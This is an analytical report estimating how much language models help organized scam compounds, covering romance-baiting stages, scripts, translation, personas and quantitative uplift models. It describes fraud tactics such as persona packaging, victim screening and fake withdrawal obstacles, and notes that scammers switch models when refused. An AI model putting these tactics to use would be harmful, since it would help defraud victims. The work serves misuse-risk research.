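# How Much Language Models Help Organized Scam Operations

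## Scam compounds and the work done in them

A scam compound is a guarded workplace where many people commit online fraud under one management. The best-known compounds are in Southeast Asia, and traffickers brought many of the workers there. Most of the work is typing. Workers called operators message strangers, keep the conversations going for days or months, and steer them toward money. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also write well in dozens of languages at any hour, so it seems clear that they help, but it is harder to say how much. The industry was already large when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so any help from models is in addition to the written scripts, machine translation and very cheap labor it already relied on.

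### Where the compounds are and who works in them

The largest compounds resemble small towns. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), quotes survivors who described sites of more than 500 acres, with armed guards, high walls topped with barbed wire, and supermarkets, hair salons, brothels and casinos inside. Jacob Sims, who studies transnational crime at Harvard's Asia Center, told Fortune (2025) that the compounds "look like penal colonies", with guard towers that face inward. Gangs also work from hotels, gated houses and single apartments. One compound can hold several fraud businesses, each calling itself an online investment company, while the compound's managers supply food and dormitories and arrange protection from the local authorities.

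*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) identifies more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, and reports that many others were probably missed. OHCHR places 74% of all compounds in the Mekong region, based on satellite images and reports from the ground. Others have appeared in South Asia, the Gulf states, West Africa, the Americas and some Pacific islands. Chinese-speaking crime syndicates run most of the Southeast Asian compounds. Many of these syndicates began in casinos and online gambling, and used their buildings and recruiting networks for fraud when the pandemic emptied the casinos. Militias, local strongmen and politically connected landowners protect them.

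Most workers are in their twenties and thirties. Many answered a false job advertisement, crossed a border and then lost their passports, and they face beatings if they miss their quotas. Sources disagree about how many are captives. OHCHR holds that recruiters deceived the majority about the work or the conditions. DeSombre (2026), testifying to the US Senate for the State Department, made the weaker claim that the workforce is "increasingly professionalized and sometimes coerced". The share of captives matters for AI use because a syndicate weighs the cost of a model against the cost of its workers, and captives earn almost nothing.

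In Ukraine, Georgia, Israel and the western Balkans, scam call centers have for years hired local people who choose the work and earn salaries and commissions. These call centers rent offices in cities, rely more on the telephone than on text, and specialize in fake trading platforms and in posing as banks or police. Evidence about AI in compounds may not apply to call centers, or vice versa, because they differ in wages, languages and how much of the work is done in writing.

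Nobody has a reliable count of the compound workforce. OHCHR cites an estimate of at least 300,000 people from 66 countries, but warns that detailed data are scarce, partly because authorities often fail to screen the people they release. The estimate probably also predates the largest crackdowns, since it is almost identical to a figure from 2024, before those crackdowns, of 305,000 people in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, reported by the Nepali news site Khabarhub.

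The loss estimate closest to the compounds covers only American victims. In *Hearing with Senate Foreign Relations Committee on the SCAM Act*, Bedard (2026) gave the State Department's initial estimate that scams based in Southeast Asia took $12.5 billion in 2025, a number the department expects to rise considerably. Fortune (2026), citing the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, reported a much larger range of $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion for the same year. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) describes that range as covering scams across East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand, so it is not an estimate of what compounds take.

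Governments have cracked down hard on the industry since late 2025, and it has mostly moved elsewhere. In October 2025 the United States and Britain sanctioned 146 targets linked to Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that US prosecutors accuse of running compounds, and Myanmar's military raided KK Park, a huge site on the Thai border. Cambodia arrested Prince Group's founder, Chen Zhi, and sent him to China in January 2026, and by August its government claimed to have closed more than 700 scam centers in a year. Tech Policy Press reported that FBI agents had joined Thai authorities to examine thousands of phones and other devices from Shunda, a compound in Myanmar that had shut down. But *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026), an Associated Press and FRONTLINE investigation published by DVB, used satellite images to count at least 25 new compounds deep inside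 Myanmar since the crackdown. In July 2026 the junta announced that it had demolished 69 buildings at Shwe Kokko, another border hub, but residents said the campaign was for show and the scams continued, according to Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar’s Myawaddy Despite Junta’s Staged Crackdowns* (2026). Later that month gangs south of the town of Myawaddy began leaving for Three Pagodas Pass, according to residents cited in Burma News International's *Telecom Scam Operations Relocate to Three Pagoda Pass Amid Crackdown Pressure* (2026). In October *Myanmar Military Takes Down Chinese Scam Call Center* (Chaiyaporn, 2026) reported that scammers were still fleeing into remote border areas. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has also noted a rise in operations inside China that target only foreigners. These raids and relocations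 make AI's effect harder to find in the industry's totals, because they happened in the same months that scammers were adopting new software.

### From first message to blocked withdrawal

Romance baiting is the fraud most closely tied to the compounds. The scammer builds a romantic or friendly bond by text, then steers the victim into a fake investment. Many people call it pig butchering, after the scammers' own image of fattening an animal before slaughter, but Interpol has asked people to stop using the name because it shames victims. Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages, Hook, Line and Sinker. Their interviews with 145 insiders and five victims show how a typical case unfolds.

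The Hook covers first contact and screening. A man answers a text that seems meant for somebody else and finds the sender friendly. The sender is a persona, an invented identity with photographs and a life story. One survivor from Myawaddy had played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, a trade that made her look financially independent and that few men ask detailed questions about. Within the first few conversations, the operator has to learn the man's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and experience with investing. The team then drops people who have little money, answer rarely or stay suspicious. This man passes, so the operator suggests moving to an encrypted app, away from any platform that might have noticed the fraud.

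In the Line stage, which can last weeks or months, she writes often enough to become part of his day. She shares his interests and values, and tells him about a past that fits her photographs. More than one operator may be writing as her. She gradually brings up money, giving advice as someone who has done well and showing him forged evidence of her gains. In the rare cases when a victim gets a video call, the syndicate uses a stand-in or face-swapping software.

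Some operations work faster. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar, told the AP reporters that he had four days to make each target fall in love. He posed as "Ella", a 28-year-old from Singapore, and wrote to more than 100 people at a time across dozens of profiles, while supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks. The records he smuggled out list about 50,000 targets in one month.

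In the Sinker stage, the syndicate takes the man's money. Once he trusts her, the operator must pass the conversation to a senior colleague. The man opens an account on a trading platform that the syndicate controls, deposits a small sum and sees it grow. He asks for some of it back and the money arrives, which persuades him more than anything she could write. He then makes larger deposits, each presented as urgent. When he tries to withdraw a serious amount, the platform shows a fee he must pay first, a frozen account or a system error, and the scammers use each obstacle to get him to send more. The scam ends when he has nothing left or gives up. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

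Most of the labor goes into the conversations before that point. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on Hook and Line. The remaining 13% handled the Sinker, along with management, money laundering and technical systems. If a language model can replace or speed up any of these workers, it will most likely be those who write the early messages.

Organized scammers run other frauds too. In a task scam, the victim earns small payments for simple online chores, such as rating products, and must then deposit money to keep working or to withdraw the earnings shown on the screen. In investment chat groups, a supposed expert gives tips and supposed fellow investors, some or all of them scammers, celebrate their profits. In police impersonation, a scammer posing as an officer accuses the target of a crime and demands money to settle the matter or keep savings "safe".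 In recovery scams, fake lawyers or officials offer to recover money that people have already lost, for a fee. The FBI's complaint center received more than 10,500 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. These schemes depend on writing to very different degrees. Much of police impersonation happens by voice or video, so a text model is less useful for it than for a romance scam carried out over weeks of messages.

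### The AI terms

A language model is a program that its developer trains on an enormous quantity of writing to continue text plausibly, and then trains further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. It can turn a clumsy draft into fluent Portuguese or suggest a reply to a message that an operator pastes in. Gressel and colleagues write that a model learns the language of empathy and rapport from the fiction, dialogue and supportive exchanges in its training text. It can also use details from earlier in a conversation, as long as they fit within the amount of text it can take in at once.

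Anyone who builds a service on a model can give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation and that the person chatting normally never sees. A shop might use one to make the model answer as a polite sales assistant. A system prompt can also keep a persona consistent over many days. Developers connect a model to other software through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to the model and receive the reply, usually at a price that depends on the amount of text. Wrapper software has its own interface and uses APIs to pass its users' requests to one or more AI models, so the users may not know which company's model is answering.

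AI companies try to prevent misuse at several points. The model may refuse a request that looks harmful. A separate program, called a content filter, checks messages for prohibited material and can block them. Companies can also review an account's activity over time and ban it. Refusals and filters mostly target openly harmful content, such as hate speech, threats or instructions for crimes, which an affectionate message about someone's day doesn't contain.

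Developers have much less control over open-weight models. Anyone can download one and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see the conversations and has no account to close.

### Use, saved work and stolen money

A syndicate can use a language model every day and gain little from it. Uplift is the difference the model makes compared with the baseline, which is what the operation could do without it. A scam compound's baseline is high because it already has a playbook (the written scripts and instructions that operators follow), ordinary machine translation, and a room full of workers whom the managers hardly pay.

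Suppose a hypothetical operator can keep up 40 conversations in a shift with the playbook and a translation program, and 60 with a language model. The extra 20 are task uplift, meaning work done faster or better. If the same number of victims still send the same amount of money that month, outcome uplift, meaning more victims or more money taken, is zero. This could easily happen, because the additional targets may be people who would never have paid, or the senior staff who handle the Sinker may have no time for more cases. The syndicate might still profit by taking the same sum with fewer operators. A language model could also make the messages more convincing without making the operator faster, so that more people pay.

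Koorimannil's month in Myanmar shows that a scam operation's use of AI can be clear while the uplift remains unknown. The software on which he worked ran on AI models from American companies, so the operation clearly used them. But the figure of 50,000 is only the number of people targeted. Measuring task uplift would also require the number that a similar operator reached with a playbook and older translation tools. Measuring outcome uplift would require the amount of money each operator brought in.

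## What fieldwork shows about scripts, translation and invented identities

The evidence on how the scams ran before language models comes from people who worked in the compounds, papers they left on their desks, and victims. Much of it dates from after ChatGPT's release, so it may not show how the scams ran without chatbots. A script that soldiers picked up in 2025, for example, may be older than chatbots or may have been written with one.

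### Interviews with 145 insiders

The most detailed account is the interview study by Gressel and colleagues, who spoke to 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 had done low-level scam work, most of them as trafficking victims. The other 30 had held senior or specialized jobs, among them team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found interviewees through aid organizations, survivor networks and their own field contacts, and accepted only people who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part. They also interviewed five scam victims from a Chinese peer-support group.

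For safety, the researchers did not record the conversations. They took detailed notes during and just after each one, sometimes with an interpreter's help, and then sorted the notes by theme. Two of them independently labeled a shared subset and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, which means they achieved 82% of the possible agreement beyond chance. If chance alone would have produced agreement on half the labels, they agreed on 91%. That is a good score, but it doesn't show that the notes were complete, and there are no recordings to check them against.

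The interviewees are also an unrepresentative sample of the workforce, because aid groups mostly meet people who wanted to leave, and many compound workers did not. The New York Times' *At this office park, scamming the world was the business* (2026) describes Shunda Park, a compound in Myanmar that a rebel militia captured in November 2025. Its finance office held wage receipts and sick-leave forms for Chinese employees. About 900 Chinese workers refused to leave the site for more than two weeks, although it was in a war zone. Only one of the Chinese men there agreed to talk to the reporter. He said his employers had promised him 30,000 yuan a month (about $4,250) but paid him 30,000 baht (about $940), a base salary that matched the office's records. Willing, salaried staff like these probably know more than captives do about which methods bring in money, but they are the hardest to interview.

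Survivors may also prefer to describe the job as copying out a script under threat, and to say less about their own skill or initiative. A worker can be both a victim of trafficking and a perpetrator of fraud, and China has arrested some of those who returned home. The 30 senior interviewees are a partial check on this, since they had less reason to play down how the work was organized.

Gressel and colleagues mapped the staffing of one Myanmar division and found that 87% of it did Hook and Line work. They based the map on insiders' accounts, including floor plans sketched by former captives, and the operation's own personnel staff confirmed the staffing data.

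In their abstract, the researchers apply the 87% to scam labor in general and call that labor readily susceptible to automation, but one division's headcount can't support so broad a claim. Compounds vary a good deal. The Centre for Information Resilience's *How Myanmar's scam compounds work* uses satellite images to sort the sites in Myanmar alone into five types, of which the walled park is the best known. A small gang in a rented apartment might pay outsiders to launder its money, so nearly all its own staff would write messages. Headcount also differs from cost, because the people at the bottom may earn nothing while a few managers take a large share of the proceeds.

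*Scam* (Franceschini, Li and Bo, 2025) draws on fieldwork, financial investigations and interviews with survivors, but it is not a fully independent check on the interview study because Ivan Franceschini and Ling Li co-wrote both. Li had worked closely with dozens of survivors since 2022, according to a member review on NetGalley, so some of the same people may have informed both works. Seized documents and interviews with victims are better checks because other people collected them.

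### Scripts

Operators did not have to be good writers. One survivor from Myawaddy told Gressel and colleagues that the company supplied dialogues to copy and paste. It also trained workers at length in giving targets "emotional value" and in the Enneagram, a popular scheme of personality types. Another insider described a company of about 100 people in teams of 12, where trained recruits joined a "customer attracting" team and sent messages from the scripts. Team leaders answered their questions, watched them and reported anyone who disobeyed for punishment. A review of *Scam* quoted on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money describes how workers who strayed from the script had to copy it out by hand ten or twenty times, and how some who replied too slowly had to stand in the sun for hours.

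Playbooks also circulate outside the compounds. In *Fake it till you make it*, Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer (2026) gathered 42 of them from public Telegram channels that distribute such material mainly in Chinese. They stopped their analysis after 26, when further manuals had stopped adding new tactics. The shortest manuals cover a single stage of the scam in a few pages, while the longest run to more than 200 pages, and some are slides or spreadsheets. They found no text shared word for word between any two manuals, but nearly all of those that cover the whole scam list the same five facts for operators to collect about a target: age, occupation, marital status, home ownership and vehicles. The researchers could not establish who wrote the manuals or how they spread, and a manual's presence on Telegram does not prove that anyone used it.

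Documents from raided compounds are closer to what scammers actually use. *A scammer's guide* (McPherson, Huang and Levine, 2025), published by Reuters, examines two handbooks that Philippine authorities seized in 2024. One is nine pages in Chinese and lays out a seven-day plan for defrauding women in China. The operator mentions investments by the second day, tries to establish a romance by the fifth and has introduced a fake trading platform by the seventh. The other handbook, 13 pages in English and Chinese, covers male targets. Reuters could not confirm that anyone had used either handbook in a scam, but two former compound workers told its reporters that they had followed seven-day scripts, and one of them had used a similar manual.

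Written instructions turned up at newer sites as well. Thailand's military seized O'Smach, a huge complex on the Cambodian side of the border, in December 2025 and later led journalists through it. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border* (Wu, 2026) describes scripts and notes on every aspect of the scam still lying on the desks. At Shunda Park, a militia spokesman showed The New York Times a notebook on how to cheat middle-aged women in Taiwan. Shunda Park opened only in 2024 and its scammers also used generative AI, so AI had evidently not simply replaced written instructions there.

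Two other sources are better evidence that the system itself predates chatbots. In 2023, the criminologists Fangzhou Wang and Xiaoli Zhou published a model of persuasion in these scams, based on public reports from China. Their stages of "hunting", "raising" and "killing" correspond closely to Hook, Line and Sinker, and they had already noticed that syndicates gave workers distinct roles, such as fake customer service. VOD's *White hat hacker infiltrates Cambodian scam operations* described the second source, a cache of about 14,000 messages that a cybersecurity researcher obtained from the operations' internal group chats. The messages date from mid-2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and show staff discussing fake investment documents, runaway colleagues and the desperation of victims.

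Screening was just as routine. At Shunda Park, a 22-year-old Malaysian named Kason spent more than a year sending greetings to strangers, and faced a beating if fewer than 5% of them answered. Operators following the bilingual handbook from the Philippines were supposed to drop any target who was still slow to respond at the end of the third day. These crude rules work because a greeting takes almost no effort to send and the operation loses nothing if it fails. Operators usually didn't make the decisions that needed judgment. A survivor from Myawaddy said that workers passed the details they had gathered to the team, which decided whether to continue and labeled the target accordingly.

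Frightened workers cheated on their quotas, though. Ivan, a captive at Shunda Park, often wrote down false phone numbers when his bosses wanted a progress report, according to DVB (2026). Managers may therefore not have known exactly how productive their operators were, and researchers who obtain a compound's records will have the same problem.

The handover to senior staff is one of the best-supported findings in the interview study. Gressel and colleagues report that 127 of 145 insiders described it, although elsewhere in the paper they attribute it to all 145. The bilingual handbook requires operators to pass a target to a senior Chinese worker once the target starts talking about finances. One former worker told Reuters that a team leader often took over when a victim was about to transfer money. The handover also limits what most survivors can know. One survivor in the interview study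 described passing the account to another team once the relationship felt stable, and never learned how that team took the money. Low-level workers make up four-fifths of the interviewees, so the study is far more informative about how operators spent their days than about how much the scams earned.

By the time chatbots arrived, a syndicate already had its wording, its order of topics and its screening rules, and could copy them for every new recruit at no cost. But its scripts couldn't answer unexpected messages, and the playbooks contain several attempts to work around this. The Chinese handbook has prepared answers to a suspicious target's likely questions, and different approaches for people who are cold, career-minded or conservative, or whose parents spoiled them. One of the Telegram manuals warns against one-sided questioning, and the bilingual handbook warns against awkward chat,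 presumably because operators tend to sound as if they are reading from a questionnaire. A language model that reads the target's last message and drafts a fitting reply would help with this problem, and with the slow typing for which managers punished people.

How useful that help is depends on how long the conversations last, and sources differ on that. Oak and Shafiq (2025), in *Hello, is this Anna?*, interviewed 26 victims, 14 of them in the United States, and found that the trust-building phase lasted 3 to 11 months. One participant had talked to the scammer for nearly six months before investments came up. The handbook's plan takes seven days, and Koorimannil's supervisors in Myanmar gave him four days to make a target fall in love.

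Part of the gap may come from how Oak and Shafiq found their participants. They advertised on X, on mailing lists and in Reddit forums about scams, received 64 responses, and accepted only English speakers who would show evidence of what had happened. The participants were mostly men, with a mean age of 48, and had lost between $600 and $185,000. People who spent half a year in a false relationship may be more likely to join such forums, and more willing to talk to a researcher, than people who lost money in a week. But the difference may also be real, with some operations spending a long time on a few people and others moving quickly through thousands. A slower operation writes far more to each victim, so a model could save it more labor per victim. In a four-day scam, a model would help more with handling many targets at once.

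### Translation

Working in the targets' languages was harder than finding the right wording. Compound bosses are mostly Chinese and most of the known manuals are in Chinese, but the targets may live anywhere. At O'Smach, the notes for defrauding Americans were in Chinese, so someone had to translate them into English. The bilingual handbook includes times of day for contacting men in Brazil, but Reuters does not mention Portuguese in its description of the document.

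Before chatbots, a syndicate could use workers who spoke the target's language or give everyone a translation program. Shunda Park had more than 3,500 workers from nearly 30 nations, including Russia, France, Namibia and Zimbabwe. Some of this variety may be accidental, since traffickers took people who had answered advertisements for different jobs, but it was useful because it gave the syndicate speakers of many languages. A captive who writes good French costs the syndicate no more per month than one who doesn't, although recruiters may have to search longer to find one, and the syndicate loses the skill if the worker escapes or a family pays a ransom.

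Asyalı and colleagues, summarizing earlier work by Wang and the criminologist Volkan Topalli, list translation programs among the scammers' usual tools, alongside fake profiles and encrypted messaging apps. How well these programs worked is less clear. An insider who spoke no English told Gressel and colleagues that ChatGPT was much better than Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones. This is only one worker's opinion, but it is useful because it compares the chatbot with the tool the worker would otherwise have used. It also suggests that a literal translation of a tender message can be accurate but still get the tone wrong, and romance baiting depends mostly on tone.

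Even so, the older methods were good enough to take the scam abroad. Wang and Zhou date its expansion into Western countries to the years after 2018, well before ChatGPT's release. This is a strong reason to doubt that romance baiting needed language models to reach the English-speaking world. The models may have made more difference in languages for which translation programs were poorer and captives who spoke them were harder to find. Koorimannil, whose native language is Malayalam, used AI-based software to write to people in at least 17 countries, according to AP's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026). His targets included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a dairy farmer in Georgia, and a compound could not easily have kept speakers of all the languages he needed on every shift.

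Victims' accounts provide only limited evidence of how much language barriers hold scammers back. All of Oak and Shafiq's participants spoke fluent English, and the scammers' messages had convinced every one of them. The study does not include people who noticed stilted English and stopped replying, because they never became victims, but better translation might have caught them. Victims also cannot tell whether a fluent message came from a bilingual worker, a translation program or a chatbot. To measure the language bottleneck, researchers would need to know what share of targets dropped out of conversations because of the language, with and without a model, and none of the fieldwork reports this.

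Speech limited operators more than writing did. In the Chinese handbook, the operator telephones the target early on, and the persona's hometown has to match the operator's regional accent. Only a native speaker of Chinese could carry out that plan. With foreign targets, the same operator would have had to keep to text or have a colleague make the call. Text is particularly important for the smaller operations inside China that, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, target only foreigners. If their staff are mainly Chinese, as seems likely, they have no captive workers from 30 countries to draw on and must rely on software for nearly everything they write.

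### Personas

False identities and fake websites were cheap. The boss of one Myawaddy operation bought phone numbers and identity documents in bulk from data brokers, and workers used them to open social media accounts. Gressel and colleagues report that the identities behind such profiles often cost $70 to $100. A copy of a fake investment website cost a little over $200, according to a survivor from Sihanoukville in Cambodia who had heard the price from a team leader. The same survivor explained that operators knew they would soon have to change accounts, which was one reason they persuaded targets to leave dating apps.

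The life stories were elaborate. At O'Smach, Wu found a 24-page character sketch of "Mila", who had made a lot of money trading gold options and whose husband had died of leukemia when their daughter was a baby. She had been bullied as a child, and her parents had sent her to live with an uncle in South Africa. The man in the Philippine handbook has been divorced for six years, has a daughter who lives with his former wife, and has a management job with the state oil company Sinopec outside China, which gives him a reason not to meet targets in person. Other details are adapted to the woman being targeted. He is always a year or two older than she is, and his mother lives near her, but not near enough for them to have acquaintances in common.

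Manuals in the Telegram collection call this work "packaging". The aim is a persona who is rich but modest, devoted to family and good to strangers, without seeming too perfect. One manual advises against photographs in which the persona looks too handsome. Another lets the operator claim to be unmarried, divorced or widowed, depending on the target's age and situation.

A chatbot could write Mila's biography in a minute, and may have done so, since nobody has dated the document. The saving would be small. A persona can be reused for thousands of targets, so even a week spent writing one adds almost no work per conversation. Staying in character for months is harder. Both the bilingual handbook and Reuters' interviewees indicate that several scammers may write to the same target, and each of them has to remember what Mila said about her uncle in March. A long biography helps with facts its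 writer thought of in advance, but not with details an operator made up last night. A model with the earlier conversation in its context could spare the next operator a lot of reading.

Victims checked the stories against other evidence. In Oak and Shafiq's study, 77% had connected with the scammer on at least one other social network. The profile there matched what the scammer had told them, and they counted this among their important reasons for believing. One participant remembered a LinkedIn page with detailed projects, testimonials and thousands of connections. The researchers collected 53 such profiles and later found none of them online, either because the scammers had discarded them or because the platforms had removed them. A profile with a history and thousands of contacts takes time to build or money to buy, and fluent text alone can't produce one.

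Operators also needed a steady supply of photographs. A survivor told Gressel and colleagues about a "materials team" that supplied pictures on demand, so that an operator who claimed to be at the beach could send a beach photograph immediately. Some members of that team generated the images with AI, but they used image software, which a language model would not have replaced.

Live calls were the hardest part of a persona to fake, and most of Oak and Shafiq's participants had none during the trust-building months. Seven had audio calls with the scammer and three had video calls, so at least 16 of the 26 had neither. For video calls that scammers couldn't avoid, Shunda Park had suites with shelves of fake business books and imitation modern art, to suit the persona of a successful investor. One all-male team that posed as soldiers shared a laptop with face-swapping software, so that several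 men could appear as the same person. A participant in Oak and Shafiq's study recognized the woman on a video call from her photographs, and her dress from a picture she had sent earlier that day. This suggests that a real woman was working for the scammers, although face-swapping software could have altered both the picture and the call.

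## How to calculate the help a model gives

A model's uplift can vary severalfold depending on what scammers were using before, so a claim that it makes them twice as productive means little without that baseline.

### Three baselines

The hypothetical operator described earlier keeps up 40 conversations in a shift with a playbook and a translation program, and 60 with a language model. In the same example, the operator could manage only 10 with no tools, and 57 with the next-best model the syndicate could get. All four numbers are illustrative. The language model lets the operator keep up six times as many conversations as with no tools, 50% more than with the playbook and translation program, and about 5% more than with the next-best model.

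The first figure is the most impressive but the least useful, because the compounds had playbooks and translation programs long before they had chatbots. Scripts plus machine translation is the right baseline for measuring what language models as a group have added since late 2022. The next-best model is the baseline for a narrower question that every AI company faces, which is how much it can prevent by refusing. An operator turned away by one provider will switch to another model if one is available, rather than go back to a translation program, so the syndicate loses 3 conversations a shift instead of 20. It would lose all 20 only if every provider refused and nobody in the compound could run an open-weight model.

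Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call this kind of comparison marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask how much risk open-weight models add relative to older technology, closed models or some other reference point. Their framework has six steps. An analyst first describes the threat, including the attackers and their resources, then the risk that already exists without the model, and then the defenses already in place. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk despite those defenses, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. For romance baiting, the existing risk would include everything that compounds took with playbooks alone, and the existing defenses would include the account bans and bank checks that already stop some of the fraud.

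When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. One was Hazell's 2023 study of spear-phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent emails tailored to each recipient. It didn't describe existing defenses, provide evidence of marginal risk or state its uncertainties. Such gaps don't make a study wrong, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, but a study with them can't show that the models increased the risk. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

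The third baseline also has a weakness. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that if companies judge each release only against the models already available, total risk can grow exponentially while each step looks small. In the example above, eight successive models, each 5% better than the last, would take the operator from 40 conversations to 59, yet each provider could truthfully say that its own model had added very little. The third baseline is therefore suitable for judging one provider's refusal, but not the combined effect of the whole industry.

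### From contacts to takings

All of this concerns task uplift. To see how it might become outcome uplift, it helps to write a scam operation's takings as a product:

takings = contacts × reply rate × share brought to trust × share who pay × average loss

An illustrative month might begin with 50,000 contacts, the number in Koorimannil's records, and a reply rate of 5%, the minimum that Kason's bosses demanded at Shunda Park. That gives 2,500 replies. If operators win the trust of 4% of those people, 100 are ready for the Sinker, and if 10% of them pay, there are 10 victims. At an average loss of $5,000, the month brings in $50,000. The last three values are guesses, and the first two come from different compounds. The $5,000 loss is also low for romance baiting. In *The Business of Exploitation*, a study of the industry's finances for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized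 Crime, Amerhauser and Thill (2025) put the average single transfer in these scams at $4,593 in 2023, and victims often made several.

Different uses of a model could change different factors. Faster writing frees time for more contacts. Better translation also adds contacts, because staff can target countries whose language nobody in the compound speaks. It may also raise the reply rate and the share of targets who come to trust the scammer, if targets no longer notice stilted phrasing. Drafting replies from the chat history should mostly affect trust. Helping senior staff answer doubts about the trading platform could raise the share who pay, and helping to pick out wealthier people could raise the average loss.

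Because the factors multiply, a 10% gain in each of the three middle factors raises takings by 33%. A loss in one factor can also cancel a gain in another. If an operation doubles its contacts by writing to people who are half as likely to answer, its takings don't change.

Researchers who model other AI risks use a similar breakdown. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates risk from factors including attempts per attacker, the chance that each tactic works and the damage from a successful attack. Its companion paper on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), distinguishes volume uplift (more attacks), efficacy uplift (a better chance that an attack succeeds) and target uplift (reaching larger, more valuable and better defended victims). In the takings formula, contacts correspond to volume, the three middle factors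 to efficacy, and average loss roughly to targets. Both papers start from attackers who use little or no AI, which is close to the second baseline here. Experts then translate evidence such as benchmark scores into changes in each factor, so the precision of the results depends on their judgment.

### The labor limit

A model that speeds up writing can help only the people who write. In the one Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, these operators made up 87% of the staff. If they did nothing but write and a model doubled their speed, the division could produce the same conversations with half of them, or 43.5% of the original staff. It would still need the other 13%, for a total of 56.5%. Output per worker would therefore be 1 / 0.565, or 1.77, times as high.

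If w is the share of staff who write and s is how many times faster they become, then

staff needed for the same output = (1 − w) + w/s

The same formula is called Amdahl's law in computer engineering, where it gives the gain in a program's speed when only part of it runs faster. At five times the writing speed, the division's gain is 3.3 times, and at ten times the speed it is 4.6. With unlimited writing speed, the operators' share falls to zero and only the 13% remains, so the gain can't exceed about 7.7 times.

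These figures describe a saving in staff, which is hard to turn into growth. A division of 300 could keep its old output with about 170 people. To use all 300 and produce 1.77 times as much, it would have to move about 30 operators into the senior, technical and money-laundering jobs, because that work would grow too. A captive who has spent months pasting from a script may not be able to take over a victim's investment account right away.

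Assuming that operators only write overstates the help a model gives, because they also send photographs, switch accounts, report to team leaders and wait for replies. If a model can speed up only half of their working time, doubling the speed of that work brings a gain of 1.28 times, and even unlimited speed brings only 1.77. The gain could also be larger than calculated, because the 13% includes managers and technicians, who may not have to double in number when the conversations do, and a model might help them as well. The upper limit of 7.7 therefore holds only if the other jobs grow in proportion to the conversations and nothing speeds them up.

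### Other limits on the money

In the illustrative month, 100 people reach the point of trust and takings are $50,000. If better translation lifts the reply rate from 5% to 6%, 120 people are ready for the Sinker, and takings should rise to $60,000. But if the senior staff can handle only 100 cases and can't tell which of the 120 would pay, takings stay at $50,000 and the extra 20 people wait until they lose interest.

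Senior staff are probably the hardest limit to remove. The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed considered the Sinker stage too important to automate, because a mistake there can waste weeks of work. But the stage is short, so a few closers can serve many operators. A syndicate with more trusting targets than it could handle would also have a strong reason to train more closers.

Scammers need accounts to send messages from, and platforms keep closing those accounts. They also need targets who haven't already received several "wrong number" messages that month. When every syndicate has the same model, they all compete for the same targets, and the reply rate may fall for all of them. For scams that draw victims through paid advertisements, the advertising budget can matter more than the speed of replies, and AI companies' investigations contain some evidence that advertising drove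 results.

A scam operation also has to collect and launder the money. Amerhauser and Thill describe a market in which the operation tells an intermediary, called a gateway company, how much it expects to receive and from which country. The gateway company finds a laundering crew with suitable bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets, and both take fees that depend on the amount, the countries involved and the risk. A model that writes excellent Portuguese is therefore little help until the operation has a way to collect money from Brazil. But laundering looks more like a cost than a fixed limit. One online marketplace, Huione Guarantee, which called itself a neutral guarantor, reportedly handled $49 billion in mostly illicit-looking payments from 2021, and a single compound with more money to launder would hardly exhaust a market of that size.

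### Whom it pays to pursue

So far the calculations have treated the choice of targets as fixed. Cheaper conversation could also change whom a syndicate targets, an idea that goes back to *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012). The paper discusses emails that promise a share of a hidden fortune. Sending them costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence that takes a scammer's time. Most people who reply will never pay, so the time spent on them is wasted.

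In Herley's model a population contains a small share of viable targets, written d, who will pay if the scammer pursues them. Each one brings a net gain of G. Pursuing anyone else costs C and brings in nothing. Pursuing everybody is profitable if the gains exceed the losses:

d × G > (1 − d) × C, which is the same as d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable targets, attacking everyone is profitable only when the gain from a success is more than 99 times the loss from a failure. Otherwise, the scammer has to choose targets using whatever clues separate likely payers from the rest. This explains why some scam emails are absurd. A story about a Nigerian fortune drives away nearly everyone who would have taken up hours of work before becoming suspicious, and leaves the most gullible. A more plausible email would attract more victims but earn less.

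The compounds' rules for dropping people who are poor, slow or suspicious also screen out unlikely victims, but at a later point. A friendly text to a wrong number puts off few people, so the operator has to screen them by hand over the first days of conversation. Syndicates do this because conversation takes a lot of staff time, so they have less reason to screen if a model greatly reduces that time.

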